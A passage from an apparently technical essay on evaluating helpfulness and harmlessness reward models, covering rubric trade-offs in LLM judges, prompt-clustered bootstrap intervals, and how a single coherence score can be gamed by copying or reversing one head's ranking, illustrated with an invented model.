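The report should also state which policy generated the responses, what counts as a tie, the checkpoint and batch size used for the gradients, how many times the developers trained each model, and the weights in the total score, if there is one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show what can happen when nobody specifies a trade-off. They gave six language-model judges exact scores on each criterion but no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. The judges made no mistakes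 when one response was better on every criterion or when the two were equal. On 1,345 pairs with conflicting scores, where the instructions didn't determine a winner, they still picked one in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. In another test, with ordinary text, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol didn't state the trade-off behind its verdict on 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### Intervals that respect prompts

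Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, because a reward model that misinterprets a question may get all four of that question's pairs wrong. If the 2,000 pairs were independent, the interval for helpfulness accuracy would be 79.4% ± 1.8 points. If correct answers within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.3}$, or 1.38, to ± 2.4 points.

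Testers can use a bootstrap to get such intervals without estimating the correlation. They draw 500 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 500 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all four pairs for every prompt drawn and recalculate the measure. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two reward models, they use the same draws for both and calculate the interval for the difference.

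Resampling prompts isn't enough for every row. The gradient rows need fresh batches instead, and the interference rows also need repeated training runs.

### Why a single coherence score is easy to game

A developer who wants to summarize the report in one number can't use agreement between the heads, because copying one head's scores into the other makes agreement perfect. Copying would also raise a number that combines agreement with accuracy. The table compares the invented model with two altered versions, one whose harmlessness head copies the helpfulness ranking and one whose harmlessness head reverses it.

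| | Original | Copied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the two heads | 79.0% | 74.0% | 55.4% |
| Agreement between the heads | 74.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of accuracy and agreement | 76.9% | 87.0% | 27.7% |
| Joint accuracy on conflict pairs | 52.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Joint accuracy on other pairs | 72.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

Copying raises the mixed score by ten points. Joint accuracy on conflict pairs reveals the copying, but a developer could game that measure by reversing the ranking, which raises joint accuracy from 52% to 77%. Each trick fails badly on the other set of pairs, so a report needs a row for each set.

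Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared judges' reasons with experts', because one vague reason could match several specific ones. They solved it by letting each reason match only one other.

If a leaderboard must use a single number for the scores, the plain average of the two joint accuracies is more defensible. It is 62% for the original model, 40% for the copy and 38.5% for the reversal, and neither copying nor reversing can raise it above 50%. But a model could get the same 62% by missing real trade-offs or by predicting ones that don't exist, and the average doesn't measure gradients or interference.
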